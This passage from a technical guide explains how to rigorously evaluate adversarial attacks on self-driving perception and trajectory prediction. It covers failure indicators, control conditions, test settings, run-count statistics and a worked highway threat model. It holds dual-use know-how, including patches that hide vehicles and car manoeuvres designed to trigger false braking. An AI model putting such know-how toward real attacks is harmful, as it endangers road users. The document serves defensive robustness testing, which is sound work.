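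Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item on it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that weak defences kept appearing after the list was published, including all thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. They propose six warning signs of a failing attack that a program can measure during the attack's search.

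| Warning sign | How to measure it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the component that blocks it with a smooth approximation |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average under tiny random changes to the input | Average over many random draws |
| Discarded success | The search passed through a working attack but returned a later point that fails | Keep the best point found |
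| Unfinished search | The best loss still improved by 1% or more of its total range in the last ten rounds | Use more rounds or larger steps |
| Success on the wrong model | The attack fools the simplified model used in the search but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the input without limit | Change the loss |

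The third sign comes from a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries. They also stress that a search with no warning signs may still miss a failure that a stronger attack would find.

Randomness in trajectory predictors can unintentionally obscure their gradients. Many predictors draw random numbers to generate several possible futures, so the gradient changes each time the model runs. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) addresses this by computing the gradient along a path through the model that involves no random draws.

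Randomness can also be a deliberate defence. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) adapt randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of its input and combines the outputs. They report that it made several predictors more robust without reducing their accuracy on ordinary data. To test such a defence, the evaluator should first fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack works, then restore the randomness and average the gradient over many random draws.

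Standard attack software can miss most of the failures when a defence uses randomness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested an image classifier that combines randomly altered copies of a picture at several resolutions. The classifier labelled 62% of small photographs correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, but only 11% under attacks adapted to the defence.

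Two easy checks would have revealed the problem. A plot of the loss around one image showed many sharp spikes, where a gradient search easily gets stuck. The original attack passed the planted-example test only 60% of the time.

The retest's first published results were also wrong, because an early version of its program changed pixels by up to ten times the allowed amount. The researchers now recommend saving every attacked input to disk and checking it with a separate program. For a driving test, that program should measure the size of the final poster or the acceleration along the final path, then run the original model on the saved input.

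### Controls

Even when an attack is strong, some of the failures in a test may have other causes. Three controls help separate the attack's effect from those causes. The table gives examples for a poster that hides a parked car.

| Control | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | The same approach without a poster | The detector misses this car anyway |
| Random change of the same size | A poster with the same dimensions and colours in a random pattern | Any visual clutter of that size hides the car |
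| Harmless object in the same place | An ordinary advertisement of the same size | Everyday objects on the boot cause the same miss |

If the random poster works as well as the computed one, the detector has a serious weakness, and an attacker needs no knowledge of the model to exploit it. If the advertisement works too, ordinary safety testing should cover the fault, along with the errors that striped fences cause.

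The random control should be as large as the perturbation the attack actually produces. Under an L-infinity budget of 8, PGD often pushes pixels to the limit, so the matching control adds either +8 or −8 to each value at random. Noise drawn evenly from between −8 and 8 has a root-mean-square size of only $8/\sqrt{3}$, or about 4.6 steps, so using it as the control exaggerates the attack's advantage over random noise. For a trajectory, the random path should reach the same sideways shift and acceleration as the attack and pass the same feasibility check.

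Matched runs need the same scene, speed and lighting. If the attack runs at dusk and the control at noon, the test can't separate the effect of the poster from the effect of the light.

### What each test setting can support

No single setting provides both realism and large numbers of runs.

| Setting | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | A module's error rate over thousands of real scenes | What the vehicle would do next, and what it would then see |
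| Simulation | Effects on driving, including crashes, under repeatable conditions | Whether real sensors would respond to the attack in the same way |
| Simulation with measured perception errors | Whether errors measured on a real object would change the driving | Runs of consecutive errors, unless the simulation reproduces them |
| Small-scale vehicles | Whether an attack survives a real camera, real motors and real delays | Behaviour at road speeds and with full-size sensors |
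| Closed track | The combined response of a full-size vehicle's sensors, software and brakes | Dense traffic and collisions too dangerous to stage |
| Production cars | Whether a particular model and software version is vulnerable | Why it failed or resisted, since the software is usually hidden |

In *PASS*, Hu, Shen and colleagues describe the simulation platform on which Shen and colleagues ran their stop-sign tests, in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. They favour simulation because it is cheaper, safer, faster and easier to repeat than tests with real vehicles, though less realistic. The platform has standard slots for attacks, defences and measures, so teams can test different attacks under the same conditions.

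PASS also hosted contests with more than 100 teams. In one challenge, teams had to design a patch for the side of a lorry that would make a simulated vehicle crash into it. One patch hid the lorry from the detector more than 60% of the time but failed because the tracker kept the lorry on its list. Only a few entries caused a collision.

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links the CARLA simulator to physical hardware and vehicles. An evaluator can start with software alone, add the driving computer, and then connect a laboratory robot or a production car from makers such as Tesla and Xiaomi. The platform offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and interventions, which could help test a detectability constraint. The paper reports no attack results, so it isn't evidence about any vehicle's robustness.

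### Small vehicles on a track

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robotic vehicles. Each vehicle used a network that took in images of the road and output a point to steer towards. The attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software and had full knowledge of the network. The team ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack in each run. The table gives the average change in the steering value, in the software's own units, and the loss of frame rate.

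| Condition | Steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Random noise in the camera image | 0.196 | 1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 | 21% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 69% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | None |
| Steering output overwritten | 0.723 | 0.3% |

The random noise row is the most informative because the noise produced 72% as much deviation as the fast gradient sign method without using any knowledge of the network. With ten runs each, the difference of 0.076 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.16, so it could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues don't state the size of the noise, so the noise isn't a proper control of equal size, but the result shows that an attack without gradients could disturb the steering.

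The PGD result is also hard to interpret. The stated budget was 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 brightness steps out of 255, which is seven times the usual 8. Each search started at a random point within that budget and then took ten steps of 0.01. Those steps could move a pixel by at most 0.1 in total, while the random start could move it by up to 1. Ten well-chosen steps may still greatly affect an undefended network, but without a control that used only the random start, the test can't show how much they contributed.

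Calculating the PGD attack on the vehicle's own computer also slowed its processing, so it lost more than two thirds of its frames. Lost frames alone probably don't explain PGD's steering change of 0.419, because the delayed-frames condition lost even more frames and changed the steering by only 0.067.

Some of the reported statistics conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the delay attack's average rise in processing time runs from −1,104% to 3,738%. That range includes zero, yet the researchers mark the rise as significant at the 0.1% level. They also list sham attacks among their controls but give no separate results for them.

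The vehicles drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. At 30 frames per second, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second gets a new image every 7 centimetres, while a car at 100 km/h gets one every 93 centimetres. The small vehicles therefore had far more chances to correct an error over the same distance. The team measured steering commands but did not record lane departures or collisions, so the study shows that the attacks disturb a real control loop but not that they cause harm.

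### A real car whose controls were disconnected

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in a full-size Audi Q8 at three urban junctions. Each model forecast the car's own path. One was a simple network, one was a transformer, and the third was trained by having a second network try to tell its paths from a human driver's. The models ran live in the moving car, but their forecasts never reached its controls.

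Each model's input was 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. The attacker could change every number by up to 0.05. The table gives the final displacement error in metres.

| Junction and attack | Simple network | Transformer | Trained against a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, single-step attack | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| First, PGD | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
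| Second, single-step attack | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Second, PGD | 8.0 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Third, single-step attack | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Third, PGD | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Without an attack, every error was below 0.1 metres. PGD did more damage than the single-step attack in all nine comparisons, so its search passes that check. Under PGD, the simple network was the least affected network at the first junction and the most affected at the second, by a few centimetres. The researchers' statement that it was the most affected is therefore true only at the second junction.

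The budget is the main weakness, because 0.05 is a different physical change for each input. If the inputs are in metres and radians, it shifts a nearby car by 5 centimetres and turns it by about 3 degrees, but a change of 0.05 per metre in lane curvature turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack could also change the numbers that indicate whether a road user is present from 1 to 0.95, a value that nothing on the road could produce.

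The result therefore measures the models' worst-case sensitivity to an intruder who has bypassed perception. The study doesn't report the error from a random change of the same size or a curve of error over several budgets, so readers can't tell how much of the 8-metre error the search caused or which inputs mattered most. The real car supplied realistic live data, but the test can't show how the car would have driven.

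### How much a few runs can prove

Suppose a vehicle faces the same attack in $n$ independent runs and never commits a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 and 30 runs, this gives

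$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a vehicle that fails to stop at the sign about one time in four. For larger $n$, the limit after $n$ clean runs is approximately $3/n$. The evaluator needs 59 clean runs to bring the limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. One violation in ten runs raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

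The calculation requires runs that are alike and independent. Thirty runs spread evenly over three speeds support the 9.5% limit only for that mix of speeds. At each speed separately, the limit is still 26%. Runs that share a printed sign may also succeed or fail together. With $m$ runs per sign and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

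independent ones. Thirty runs with three signs and a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 5.5, and the limit rises to about 42%. Printing more signs would help more than driving past the same three again.

Comparisons with a control need enough runs too. If the vehicle fails in 4 of 10 attacked runs and 1 of 10 control runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. If it fails in 8 attacked runs instead of 4, that probability drops below 1%.

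These limits apply only to the attack the evaluator ran. Three hundred failure-free drives past one poster show that this poster rarely works, but a better poster could work much more often.

### One complete threat model

The following example specifies a test of a trajectory predictor in a driverless car travelling at 100 km/h on a highway. The attacker drives slightly ahead of the car in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with values from its own vehicle and roads.

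| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A driver who stays in the next lane cannot make the vehicle brake hard for a lane change that never happens | The claim names an attacker and a harm on the road, so someone can refute it |
| Access | The motion of one car, with no access to the vehicle's data | Anyone with a car has this access; an intruder in the software would need a separate test |
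| Position budget | Up to 0.9 m sideways from the lane centre | A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m on each side |
| Motion budget | Up to 2 m/s² along and across the lane, with a limit on how fast the steering can change | An ordinary car and driver can manage this |
| Driving accuracy | Random errors of about 10 cm added to each computed path | No driver follows a path exactly, so the attack has to work on average over such errors |
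| Observer | No person; the vehicle's own checks on tracked motion stay on | Nobody is at the wheel, and other drivers can't intervene in a few seconds |
| Knowledge | Full knowledge of the tracker, predictor, planner and defences, but only a forecast of other traffic | Software can leak, but nobody knows what other drivers will do |
| Success | Braking at 4 m/s² or more for at least half a second, absent from the matched run without an attack | If the braking continues, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 s is by then closing at 22 km/h |
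| Search | PGD on acceleration and steering from ten starts, plus a search that uses only outputs; both repeated with twice the iterations | One search may get stuck where the other does not |
| Controls | The unaltered path, a random path with the same largest shift and acceleration, and recorded human drift within a lane | They separate the attack from ordinary braking, from any unusual motion and from everyday driving |
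| Setting | Closed-loop simulation with measured tracking errors, then a sample on a closed track | Simulation provides the numbers, and the track shows whether the simulated tracker behaves like the real one |
| Number of runs | 300 different highway scenes for the attack and for each control, and 30 attacked runs on the track | No failures would put the 95% limit at 1% of scenes in simulation and 9.5% of runs on the track |

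The limit on motion across the lane is particularly important at this speed. Sideways acceleration equals curvature times speed squared. A limit of 0.05 per metre on the change in curvature, which other researchers credit to Cao and colleagues, would allow

$$0.05 \times 27.8^2 \approx 39 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or about four times the acceleration of gravity. To keep within 2 m/s², the curvature limit has to be about 0.0026 per metre, nearly twenty times smaller.

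The attacker's car must stay in its lane both during and after the attack. Otherwise the forecast of a lane change and the braking would both be correct. The evaluator can also check the test itself by removing the position limit and letting the car cut in close ahead, which should make the self-driving vehicle brake. If it doesn't, a result of no false braking may only mean that the predictor's output isn't reaching the planner.

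The evaluator should repeat the test with position limits of 0.3 and 0.6 metres to plot the failure curve, and run it once with an attacker who has only a surrogate predictor. If the vehicle brakes in 40 of 300 scenes under attack, in 36 with the random path and in 2 with the unaltered path, the predictor overreacts to unusual motion in general, so keeping its weights secret would do little to protect it.

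### Questions for judging a published result

- Is the result meant to support a security claim or a worst-case claim?
- Could the stated attacker make the change with the stated access, in units that someone could measure on the road?
- How often did the same failure occur without the attack, and with a random change of equal size?
- If the attack failed, which other searches did the researchers try, and did success rise with the budget?
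- If the result concerns a defence, did the researchers compute the attack against the defended model?
- Did they measure an error in a module or the behaviour of a vehicle, and at which speeds and distances?
- How many independent runs, scenes and printed objects does each percentage rest on?
- Did they select the reported attacks, scenes or surrogates from a larger set, and how large was it?
- Can another team obtain the code, the model and the attacked inputs and check that they stay within the budget?
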